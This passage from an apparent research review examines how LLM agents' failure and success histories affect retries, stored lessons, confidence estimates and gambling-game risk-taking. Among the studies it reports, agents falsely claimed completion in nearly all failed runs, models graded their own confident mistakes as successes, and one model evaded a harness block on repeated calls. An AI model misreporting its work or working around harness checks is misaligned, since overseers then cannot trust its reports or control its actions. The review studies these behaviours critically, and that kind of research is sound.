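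Less repetition did not bring more success either. In one run, the model got around the block by repeating the call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. Also, 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the harness expected a tool call, and editing the record will not fix that. Only the instruction not to repeat calls raised success, by 17 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 33), and its effect on repetition was unclear. These results come from one tiny model on a few tasks. Within each model family, larger models had a weaker tendency to repeat the failed call, and Gumaan tested no model larger than 1.7 billion parameters.

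### The case for a fresh start

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, makes a mathematical case for clearing the context before a retry. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p₀ on its first attempt and with a lower probability p₁ on each later one, because its failed attempts are still in the context. Its chance of success within K attempts is then

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

With a cleared context, every attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and the chance of at least one success in K attempts rises to 1 − (1 − p₀)^K. Clearing is always better in this model, but only because the model assumes that old attempts do harm and contain nothing useful.

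To estimate the harm, Yang uses Verdent's published results for its programming agent. The agent solved 76.1% of tasks on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts with the same success rate would have solved 98.6%. Yang attributes the whole shortfall to the context, which puts p₁ at 11.3%. The formula matches the data almost exactly because Yang chose its one unknown number to fit a single observation.

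Differences in task difficulty explain the shortfall equally well. If the agent can never solve 18.8% of the tasks and solves each of the others 94% of the time, it will solve 76% on the first attempt and 81% within three, even with a clean context. Yang's data support this reading. Two other programming agents, USEagent and OpenHands, started afresh on every attempt, yet their results after five attempts fell 37 and 35 points short of what independent attempts would give. Verdent's shortfall was only 17 points, so it is not evidence that the old attempts did harm.

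Fresh attempts help when something can check the answer. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.6-27B on 165 research questions from GAIA. It answered 38.8% correctly on one attempt and 49.7% correctly at least once in three fresh attempts. But this helps only with the current question, because the agent carries nothing over to the next one. A restart also does not undo what the agent has done outside its context.

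### When the record and the world disagree

In an invented example, an agent must raise every price in ten files by 5%. Its script updates six files, then stops at the seventh because one price is blank. The agent's next step depends on what the harness does with the log entry for this failure.

| What the harness does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Deletes the entry | The agent runs the script again. Prices in six files are now 10.25% higher, and the script stops at the same blank. |
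| Rewrites the entry as a success | The agent moves on, and four files keep their old prices. |
| Keeps the entry | The agent can work out that six files are finished, but it may also copy the faulty script. |
| Deletes the entry and restores the files | The prices are correct again, but the agent has no warning about the blank. |
| Writes "Files 1 to 6 updated, 7 to 10 unchanged, blank price in file 7" | The agent can fix the blank and continue from file 7. |

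Pakhomov and colleagues tested such mismatches by changing the record and the environment separately. In their first experiment, an agent filled in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the correct entry for each cell. They collected 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over with one of four versions of the record and up to 24 steps. The wrong value stayed in the grid in every version. The score was the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong cells that held the correct value at the end.

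| Record | Correct cells |
|---|---|
| Original record | 50.1% |
| Original record and a note with no information | 50.6% |
| Original record and a note giving the mistake and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Mistake rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

Agents did worse when the mistake in the record was replaced with the right answer than when it was left in. If the main danger were that agents copy earlier mistakes, the correction should have helped. Agents may have treated the corrected cell as finished and never returned to it, but that can't be the full explanation, because about two thirds of the drop in performance was in other cells.

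The truthful note helped mostly because it supplied the correct answer. In separate runs, a note with only the correct value raised the score by 11.7 points, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that identified the mistake without correcting it had no clear effect. A working harness seldom has the correct value, so labelling errors honestly is unlikely to produce a gain this large in practice.

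The second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email. In 65 tasks, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it wrote to a database. They either kept the success message or replaced it with an error message, and either kept the write or undid it. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed the task.

| Message in the record | Write missing from the database | Write present in the database |
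|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

Agents had almost the same completion rate with a true failure message (45%) as with a true success message (49%). A false success message lowered the rate by 17 points, and a false failure message by 10. In six of eight models, the effect of the message clearly depended on whether it was true.

False failure messages also led to duplicates, as in the price example. In tasks where the write added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message and in 4% after a true success message. GPT-5.5 did so in 19% and 11% of runs, respectively.

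The wording of the messages may explain part of this. The failure message said that no data had changed, whereas the success message sometimes included details such as the ID of a sent email. Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote entries but never deleted any, so it is an inference from their results that deleting entries is dangerous in a changed environment. The inference is fairly safe, because an agent with no record of a write has as much reason to repeat it as an agent that reads that the write failed.

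### Failures that come with a solution

Agents often correct their own errors, and the record then contains both the error and the fix. A harness that removes every failure immediately would often interrupt such a correction. *When to Intervene?* covers 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of computer-use and web agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors (52%) without outside help. The median recovery took two steps in computer-use tasks and three in web tasks, though the longest took 78.

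To see whether one recovery helps with the next, the researchers paired each recovered error with every error that began after that recovery in the same run. As reported earlier, agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of the 200 pairs where both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and in 47.5% of the 413 pairs where the types differed.

This difference doesn't show that the earlier recovery helped. Every pair starts with a recovered error, so there is no comparison with later errors that followed an unrecovered one. Some types of error are easier to fix than others, and a type the agent has already fixed is probably one of the easier ones. Runs with many errors also count for more, because they contribute more pairs.

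The speed of recovery is somewhat better evidence. When an agent recovered from both errors, the second recovery took no more steps than the first in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of different-type pairs. We would expect this difference if agents reuse a fix they can still read, but nobody tested that by removing the first recovery from the context.

### Lessons and what happens when they are wrong

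An agent can keep a written lesson instead of the failed step, a practice that goes back to Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023). This avoids much of the copying problem because the lesson need not contain the failed action. In the replay experiments described earlier, a written summary of what had gone wrong reduced repeated answers to below the level seen with no history.

Reflexion still performs well with newer models. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested it on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a simulated online shop with three open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 31B. Average success on new tasks was 52.9% with Reflexion and 40.6% for an agent that stored nothing.

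But storing lessons permanently did worse than storing the original trajectories. Success averaged 53.5% with stored trajectories, 49.0% with stored lessons and 49.3% with both. The best method, at 59.9%, kept the trajectories, wrote fresh advice from them where useful for the current task, and then discarded the advice. Storing this advice for later tasks lowered success in all four settings tested. Llama 4 Scout's success on ALFWorld fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below the 29.3% it achieved with no memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next's success on the same tasks fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

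One possible cause is a cycle in which a wrong lesson leads the agent to act wrongly, the wrong actions enter the stored trajectories, and the agent draws the same wrong lesson from them again. Deleting the original lesson would not break this cycle. The evidence for this explanation is an association between earlier and later lessons, so it remains a hypothesis.

Wrong lessons are fairly common. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people check lessons from simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, looking for any that recommended a mistake the agent had just made. In an illustrative case, the rules forbid paying for a booking change with a travel certificate. The agent tries it, the system refuses, and the agent concludes that it should have done the steps in a different order. Lessons that recommended the mistake made up 22% of the total when a model wrote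 about a single attempt of its own, and 5% when a different model compared four attempts and two reviewing models both had to approve each lesson. The reviewers rejected 88% of incorrect lessons, but also 18% of correct ones.

The researchers then chose new tasks for which the agent had retrieved a lesson known to be wrong. MiniMax-M2.1 worked on the same tasks with the lesson unchanged, removed or corrected, for 60 runs each.

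| Lesson | Runs that repeated the mistake | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The model made the mistake in 30% of runs without any lesson, so the wrong lesson raised that rate by 20 percentage points. The wrong lesson also lowered the success rate by 15 points, while a correct lesson raised it by 10. If these figures held generally, storing lessons would raise the success rate on average as long as fewer than 40% of them were wrong. But the figures come from cases chosen because a wrong lesson applied, and the 10-point gain amounts to six runs out of 60.

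A lesson can also be correct but irrelevant to the task. Kansal and colleagues stored each lesson as a small set of additional weights, leaving the model's original weights unchanged. Qwen3.6-27B answered 55.8% of the GAIA questions with this method, which also allowed a final retry without the added weights. Storing lessons in weights scored 10.3 points higher than placing the same kind of reflections in the context. But loading a lesson from a different task made the agent perform worse than loading none, so the harness must also choose the right lesson.

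### What shortening can erase

Long tasks eventually fill the context, so a harness has to shorten the history whether or not it contains failures. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that this went wrong while they were training a command-line agent. The requested summaries were too long for the space available, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had already finished, the average attempt at a task grew from 22 to 30 turns, and more of these attempts ran out of time.

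The account comes from a single training run with no matched comparison, but the repeated work is what we would expect if missing history was the cause. The run also shows that losing a record of success can waste as many steps as keeping a record of failure. Anyone who saw only the rising number of turns might have blamed the reward or penalized long attempts, which would not have restored the missing history.

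A sliding window risks the same loss. It drops the oldest steps regardless of their importance, so it can remove a step that changed a file an hour ago and keep a recent run of identical errors. In the Game of 24 work described earlier, performance fell when the model could see only its last three attempts. That is weak evidence about agents that take hundreds of steps. A controlled comparison of window sizes on such agents would be more informative.

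### Choosing by what the failure changed

The choice depends first on whether the failed action changed anything outside the context. If it did, the record has to describe the current state accurately, or the harness has to restore the earlier state. Deleting the entry or rewriting it as a success is dangerous in that case, even if it makes the record look cleaner.

It is reasonable to delete a failure that had no effect and gave the agent no useful information, such as a mistyped command, as long as something else in the context is different on the next attempt. In *The Cost of Failure*, removing one such turn helped Qwen3-8B a little, and removing two helped much more. If the agent is likely to repeat the command, keeping a short description of the error is safer than deleting the entry.

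Keeping the full step is best while the agent is still working on the problem or may need to see exactly what it wrote. Editing the record helps little when a large model has a single informative error message. Replacing the words of the failed action becomes more worthwhile with each near-identical attempt, most of all for small models.

A restart suits tasks where the whole approach was wrong, the harness can reset the environment, and there is a reliable test for a good result. Adding one verified fact about the earlier failure keeps the new attempt from starting in exactly the same position. Lessons are worth storing for recurring problems if a person or program first checks them against the evidence. Without that check, it is safer to keep the trajectories and write new advice for each task. Summaries and sliding windows are unavoidable in long work, and they do least harm when the harness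 keeps a separate, complete list of finished steps and changed files.

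## How success and failure change an agent's confidence

An agent that has just failed several times might reasonably attempt fewer tasks or check its work more often. To do this well, it has to estimate its chance of success accurately from its record and then act on that estimate. Researchers have tested both steps, mostly by asking models to state their chance of success as a percentage.

### Average confidence and the ability to tell tasks apart

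Overconfidence is the gap between an agent's average estimate and its actual success rate, so it doesn't show whether the agent knows which tasks it can solve. Researchers measure that with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the agent gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it solved than to a randomly chosen task it failed. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

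| Invented task | Agent's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Solved |
| B | 85% | Failed |
| C | 75% | Solved |
| D | 65% | Failed |

The average estimate is 80% and the success rate is 50%, so this agent is overconfident by 30 points. There are four ways to pair a solved task with a failed one, and the solved task has the higher estimate in three of them (A–B, A–D and C–D), so the AUROC is 0.75. Subtracting 30 points from every estimate would remove the overconfidence and leave the AUROC unchanged. An agent that always answered 50% would not be overconfident either, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

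Stated confidence also differs from the decision to act. Suppose a contract pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure. With a chance of success p, the expected profit is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, so accepting is worthwhile only when p is above 50%. The agent in the table would accept all four contracts and earn nothing. If it accepted only contracts with an estimate of at least 70%, it would refuse D and earn $1, even though its estimates had not improved.

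### Nine contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine such contracts in a row, each for a short Python program. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and saw whether the program passed the tests. All of this stayed in the context, along with the running profit, but the model never saw how a declined contract would have turned out.

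Half of the contracts came from 271 tasks that all the original models could solve, and half from 193 that none of them could. Each model played 512 games, one for every possible sequence of nine tasks, each solvable or unsolvable, so the next task had a 50% chance of being solvable whatever had come before. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, and one that could tell the two groups apart perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

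Every model still predicted success more than 50% of the time on the ninth contract. Two models reacted differently to the same kind of experience.

| Over the nine contracts | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | Almost unchanged | Fell somewhat |
| Share of contracts accepted | Almost unchanged | Fell to about 50% by the fifth contract |
| AUROC | Rose slightly | Did not improve |
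| Profit per contract | Stayed near zero | Rose |

An estimate above 50% on the ninth contract can be rational. An agent that began with the stronger of the two 70% priors described earlier, then saw four successes and four failures, should still predict 61%. But GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimate, which is harder to justify.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it became more cautious and accepted fewer contracts. Its ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, measured by AUROC, did not improve. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, with only slight gains in AUROC. More capable models tended to learn better, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

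It is hard to say how much of this caution came from experience, because each model's instructions said that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident and should be more judicious in the future". Before each new contract, the model was also reminded to reflect on its past successes and failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 may have inferred from its failures that its estimates were too high, or it may have followed the advice to be more judicious whenever it saw a failure. GPT-4.1 hardly changed even with the same advice.

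### Why a small loss of confidence can change many decisions

Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much more than its average estimate did. Barkan and colleagues explain this by risk aversion. They looked for the estimate above which each model accepted contracts, calculated separately for each level of profit so far. At that threshold, p, a rational agent would be indifferent between accepting and declining:

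p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the profit so far and u(w) is how much the agent values it. Suppose the threshold is 70% when the profit is zero, and set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Then u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times as much as winning one. If many of the model's estimates are just above such a threshold, a small drop in confidence moves them below it.

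The researchers conclude that the models decided roughly rationally given their own estimates, mainly because a threshold predicted most decisions. However, each model wrote its estimate and then its decision on the same line, so some of the consistency may come from the model fitting its decision to the number it had just written. The researchers also checked that u always rises with profit, but this check could not fail. The equation above implies that the value of the next dollar is (1 − p)/p times the value of the last one, which is positive for any threshold between 0% and 100%.

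### What a track record can teach

The models unsurprisingly learned little from eight contracts about which tasks they could solve, because they were told only whether each program had passed, and the next task was different. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a longer record. Four models, of which the largest open-weight one had 27 billion parameters, answered 50 questions about common misconceptions and stated their confidence in each answer. A scoring rule heavily penalized confident mistakes. The researchers then placed the full record of answers and scores before new questions on other subjects.

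Expected calibration error groups similar estimates, compares each group's average estimate with its success rate, and averages the gaps. The record reduced this error only from 0.311 to 0.279 and raised AUROC from 0.641 to 0.658. With step-by-step reasoning, adding the record reduced the error from 0.166 to 0.130, while AUROC fell slightly, from 0.692 to 0.677. So the record mostly corrected the general level of confidence. The record also included an explicit statement of whether the model had been overconfident, so the model did not have to infer this from the results.

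A record of past attempts can improve how well confidence estimates rank tasks by their chance of success, if the harness selects relevant parts of the record. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stored each model's past attempts with their true outcomes. For a new task, a program found the 50 past attempts most similar in subject and stated confidence and calculated the share that had succeeded. The model then read a selection of past attempts with their outcomes and gave a new estimate. The final confidence was the average of that share and the model's new estimate. On AppWorld's simulated everyday apps, this method raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.88 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 0.83 to 0.91.

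The improvement came from the stored outcomes, since shuffling them made the estimates useless and hiding them removed the gain. But ordinary software counted the successes, so the result doesn't show that a model can extract the same information from a long record by itself.

The outcomes also had to come from outside the model. Outcomes from an independent judge that was right 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit. When the models graded their own past attempts, the results were worse than with no outcomes, because the models marked their most confident mistakes as successes. An agent working without tests or other outside checks could build up the same kind of false record.

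### Confidence during a programming task

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tracked models' confidence within individual long tasks. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported by users of open-source software. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after every call it estimated the chance that it would eventually solve the problem.

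All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC, which measures how well their confidence distinguished tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, rose early in the tasks and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence grew quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so the estimates separated at first and later converged. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better than the others.

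Progress on the tasks cannot justify this rise. An agent that has found the cause of a bug should become more confident about that task, but the average of accurate estimates across all tasks shouldn't rise. Suppose an agent correctly gives each of 100 tasks a 60% chance of success. If half go well and their chance rises to 80%, the chance for the rest must fall to 40%, and the average stays at 60%. The Sonnet models were overconfident to begin with, so their average should have fallen.

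The rise is therefore an error, but the experiment doesn't show that successes in the record caused it. As the task goes on, the record contains more successful tool calls, but also more text, more apparent progress and more of the model's own optimistic comments. The model might be giving too much weight to any of these.

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of conversation length on small and large versions of two older models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The models had to guess a city from a series of hints. The researchers sometimes replaced a hint with an exchange that contained no information, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes". They measured the probability the model assigned to the word "True" when asked whether its guess was right. For the small Llama model, this probability rose from 74% to 85%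 after the empty exchange and to 83% after a real hint. For the large Qwen model, it rose from 52% to 67% after the empty exchange and to 81% after a real hint.

The other two models showed no such rise, and in a game of twenty questions the empty exchange tended to lower the probability. The empty exchange also had small and inconsistent effects on the percentages that the models stated in words, which is how Barkan and colleagues measured confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) does report an effect on stated confidence, with models on average giving the same unfinished reasoning a higher rating when the context contained other material. Length therefore plausibly contributes to the rise, but probably doesn't fully explain it.

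Optimistic comments in a model's own reasoning can also affect what it does next. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) stopped nine open-weight reasoning models just before they finished thinking about a question. They inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", kept all earlier text identical, and then let the model answer alone or call a tool for help. In every test, models called tools more often after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. The difference was 53 to 70 points for two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3.

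These changes had little to do with whether the model needed help. In the nine smaller models, the median share of changed decisions that suited the model's ability was 42%, only 2 points more than random changes would have produced. Writing "this should work" after each edit could make an agent less likely to check, whether or not the edits are good. But the researchers supplied the inserted sentences, and the study measured tool calls, so it doesn't show that an agent's own remarks raise its later estimates.

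AUROC measured during a task is hard to interpret. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found that the step number and output length, without any statement of confidence, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 in three simulated environments. After Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict its own success, most of the improvement came from recognising difficult tasks at the first step. The model had more trouble telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. Only comparing attempts at the same task can show whether an agent learns from what happens during an attempt, because the difficulty is constant.

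### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend during programming tasks. They had separate agents estimate the chance of success before the work began and at three points during it, in addition to the reviews of finished work described earlier. The table shows all the averages.

| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% | After |
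|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

All three models became less confident as they worked, and Claude Opus 4.5's confidence ended up below its true success rate. But confidence fell in successful and failed attempts alike, and the averages for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other. The lower estimates were often closer to the true success rate, but they didn't show which attempts were likely to fail.

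Confidence rose again after the work was finished. The agent that judged the work in progress may have been less confident because it saw the steps taken so far, including the errors, because the work was incomplete, or because its instructions told it to look for signs of confusion. The final reviewer saw only the task and the finished code. A fair test would have the same reviewer judge the same finished code with and without the history of failed attempts.

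The two studies may have found opposite trends because Barkan and colleagues had the model doing the work judge itself, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used an outside agent. The models and tasks also differed, so it is too early to conclude that confidence generally rises or falls during a task.

Seeing the finished code didn't help the reviewers much. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work (0.53 to 0.64) than for those made after it (0.51 to 0.58), though the differences were within the margin of error. In one case, an agent failed to make a working change to a web browser. Beforehand, it had estimated a 45% chance of success because the change would depend on knowing an exact setting in other software. The reviewer estimated 82% after seeing plausible code.

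When the researchers asked reviewers to find bugs before giving an estimate, average confidence fell to 61% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 62% for Gemini 3 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount on good and bad solutions, so the instruction didn't help it tell them apart. In a test on 25 tasks, both GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini rated GPT's solutions higher than Gemini's, so a preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence.

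*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that agents built on GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five sets of tasks it tested. None of these comparisons changed only the agent's history of successes and failures while keeping everything else the same.

### Changing the outcome by chance

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested eleven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In each of 256 invented situations, a model had to choose between two tools. It read a log of 180 to 365 runs per tool, in which one tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. It also read that the previous run had succeeded or failed, an outcome Nakayashiki had decided in advance. One more failure should hardly matter, since it would lower the success rate of a tool that had succeeded in 255 of 300 runs from 85.0% to 84.7%.

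News of a failure by itself had almost no effect. When the better tool had just failed and the model also read an irrelevant note, it chose the worse tool only 0.4% of the time. When the note was replaced with a lesson the same model had written about the failure, it chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The lesson added no evidence to what was already in the log and the failure report.

Some of these switches may have been reasonable, since a recent failure can be a sign of an outage. The effect was about 4 points when the log included a note that failures were independent, compared with 18 points when it didn't. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect.

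The lesson clearly affected six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, by up to 35 points, but its effect on the three Claude and two GPT models was below 10 points. When the instructions allowed the model writing the lesson to say that nothing needed to change, the overall rate of choosing the worse tool after a failure fell from 11.6% to 3.1%.

This is strong evidence that current models can ignore a single chance failure when they have a clear log, and that a written interpretation of the failure can mislead some of them. But the models never stated a probability, so the experiment doesn't show whether they lost confidence in the better tool or just followed the lesson's advice.

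### When a past success replaces checking

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of an earlier success on six models from 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3. An agent first completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then got a similar one. In some runs, the tool it used changed between the two tasks without notice. For example, the calendar now expected participants under "guests" instead of "attendees". It still accepted requests in the old form, but saved the meeting without participants.

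The documentation described the current version, and agents with no earlier task usually read it when they needed to. They read it in every run where only the documentation listed the correct fields, and in 70% of runs where the meaning of a number had changed. After an earlier success, at most 6% of agents read it. Agents whose experience was out of date completed 26% to 49% of the tasks, depending on the type of change, while agents with no experience completed 88% to 100%. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

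Skipping the documentation is sensible when the tool has not changed, and agents with up-to-date experience succeeded every time. But many agents used the old field name even when the tool description in their context gave the new one. One wrote that it could search the documentation again, "but I already know the format from the previous search".

Such remarks suggest overconfidence, but the agents would behave the same way if they were copying their earlier steps. In tests that changed the form of a request, 135 of 144 earlier tasks included no documentation search, so an agent copying them would not search either. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a single check, most of the harm disappeared because the agents copied the check too. The success may therefore have affected the agents more by giving them steps to repeat than by raising their confidence.

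## Taking more risk after losses and wins

An agent can judge its chances correctly and still react badly to a loss, for example by doubling its next stake to win the money back. Its stated confidence wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent has changed how much it risks, not what it predicts. Researchers have mostly studied such reactions in gambling games, where each action puts a dollar amount at stake and the experimenter knows the odds.

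### Four reactions to one losing streak

Suppose an agent starts with $100 at a slot machine that pays three times the stake 30% of the time. It bets $10 five times and loses every time, which happens in 17% of such runs (0.7⁵). The rounds are independent, so its chance of winning the next one is still 30%. Each dollar staked returns 90 cents on average (0.3 × 3), so the agent should stop if it has been given the odds and its goal is to make the most money. The table shows four other reactions.

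| Pattern | The agent's reason | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy | A win is overdue, so its chance is now above 30% | Bets because the odds seem better |
| Hot-hand fallacy | The machine is on a cold streak, so the chance is now below 30% | Waits or bets less |
| Loss chasing | It wants the lost $50 back | Raises its stake to $25, because a win would add $50 |
| Escalation of commitment | It has already put $50 into this machine | Stays, even if the next machine wins 40% of the time |

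The two fallacies are opposite mistakes about the odds. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2002 model by Rabin that traces both to the belief that even a short sequence should look like the long-run average. After a run of losses, a player with this belief who is sure of the 30% win rate expects more wins than usual, while one who is unsure of the rate concludes that it is low. Loss chasing and escalation of commitment require no mistake about the odds. In escalation, the agent mistakenly treats a sunk cost, money that is gone whatever it does next, as a reason to continue.

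A single bet often fits several patterns. A $25 stake after five losses could come from the gambler's fallacy or from loss chasing, and an experimenter can separate them only by asking the agent to predict its chance of winning. Betting less after losses can also be correct. For example, an agent with a Beta(3, 7) belief about an unfamiliar machine's win rate should lower its estimate from 30% to 20% after five losses.

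A model that knows the odds can still show the other two patterns. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave older models one-off questions from psychology experiments. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs rationally, compared with two for the earlier Gemini 1.0 Pro. But on questions about preferences, such as a choice between a sure loss and a gamble, more advanced models gave more of the irrational answers typical of people.

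### Fixed and free stakes

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play the slot machine described above. A model started each game with $100 and played until it stopped or went bankrupt. In some games every bet was fixed at $10, while in others the model could bet any whole-dollar amount from $5 to $100. The prompt listed all earlier bets, results and balances, and pointed out any current losing streak.

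The researchers also tested all 32 combinations of five optional additions to the prompt: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximize the reward, a hint about hidden patterns, the payout, and the win rate. Each model played 50 games per combination with each kind of stake, or 1,600 games per kind of stake.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed stakes | Bankrupt, free stakes | Average rounds, fixed → free | Average free stake |
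|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% | 1.8 → 5.5 | $24 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6% | 2.6 → 7.6 | $11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 48% | 5.8 → 3.9 | $45 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 21% | 5.1 → 27.5 | $18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72% | 9.0 → 28.5 | $20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5% | 3.8 → 7.7 | $24 |

Part of this gap comes from the rules of the game. With $10 stakes, a player needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and most models stopped much sooner. The money lost is easier to compare, since every bet costs 10% of the stake on average. Llama-3.1-8B staked a total of $90 per game and lost an average of $10 when stakes were fixed, compared with $570 staked and $60 lost when it could choose them.

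Lee and colleagues measured how each result changed the models' stakes as a share of their balance. After a single loss, this share rose by an average of 58% with free stakes and 10% with fixed ones. After a single win, it rose by 28% with free stakes and not at all with fixed ones. The gap between free and fixed stakes persisted for streaks of up to five wins or losses.

### How much of the rise is arithmetic

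The loss-chasing score compares the share r staked in one round with the share staked in the next:

score after a loss = max(0, (r_next − r) / r)

A $10 stake is 10% of a $100 balance and 11.1% of the $90 that remains after a loss. A player who repeats the same stake therefore scores 11%, which accounts for the whole 10% rise with fixed stakes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and interpret the score as a measure of exposure to risk, not of deliberate increases in the stake. But the distortion grows as the stake gets larger and the balance falls.

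| Constant stake | Balance before and after the loss | Recorded rise |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $100 → $90 | 11% |
| $20 | $100 → $80 | 25% |
| $20 | $55 → $35 | 57% |
| $40 | $100 → $60 | 67% |

A model that always bet $20 could therefore score close to 58% once its balance was low. The 58% average probably includes some real increases in the dollar amount bet, but we can't tell from the score how many.

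The score also counts every fall as zero, so random variation looks like a reaction. Suppose a player tosses a coin before each round and stakes 10% of its balance if the coin lands heads and 20% if it lands tails. A quarter of the time, a 20% stake follows a 10% stake and scores 100%. All other pairs score zero, so the average is 25%, although the player ignores the result of every round. Averaging the logarithm of r_next/r would give this player a score of zero, and comparing stakes in dollars would remove the effect of the shrinking balance.

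The coin-tossing player would also score 25% after wins, close to the models' 28%. The figure for wins is still better evidence than the figure for losses in one way, because a player with a constant stake would score zero after wins, when the same stake is a smaller share of a larger balance. The models must therefore have raised their dollar stakes after at least some wins, though not necessarily because of them. The difference between 58% and 28% doesn't show that losses affected the models more than wins did, because a constant stake alone would produce a higher figure after losses.

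The score also doesn't identify the models that went bankrupt most often. Averaged over both kinds of stake, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.31 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.17, but Gemma went bankrupt in 3% of its games and Llama in 36%. In 320 of its 769 bankruptcies with free stakes, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost everything on a large first bet, before it had any result to react to.

### Choosing again after a loss

Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B that doesn't depend on the score. They gave the model more control over its stake in each condition and counted bankruptcies over 100 or 200 games.

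| Who sets the stake | Bankrupt | Average stake | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game, $70 every round | 2% | $68 | 18% | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | $37 | 45% | 1.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | $31 | 100% | 15.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31 | 100% | 15.1 |

Letting the model choose again each round raised its bankruptcy rate from 5% to 85%, a difference far too large to be chance. The average stake fell at the same time, so the model went bankrupt because it kept playing, not because it bet more each round.

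That result fits loss chasing only in the loose sense of continuing to bet after a loss. With a fixed stake of $70, a first loss leaves $30, and the model must bet all of it to continue. A model that can choose a new stake can drop to $5 and keep playing while risking much less. The experiment therefore shows that Llama-3.1-8B rarely stopped when a smaller bet was available, which is a different failure from raising the stake to recover a loss.

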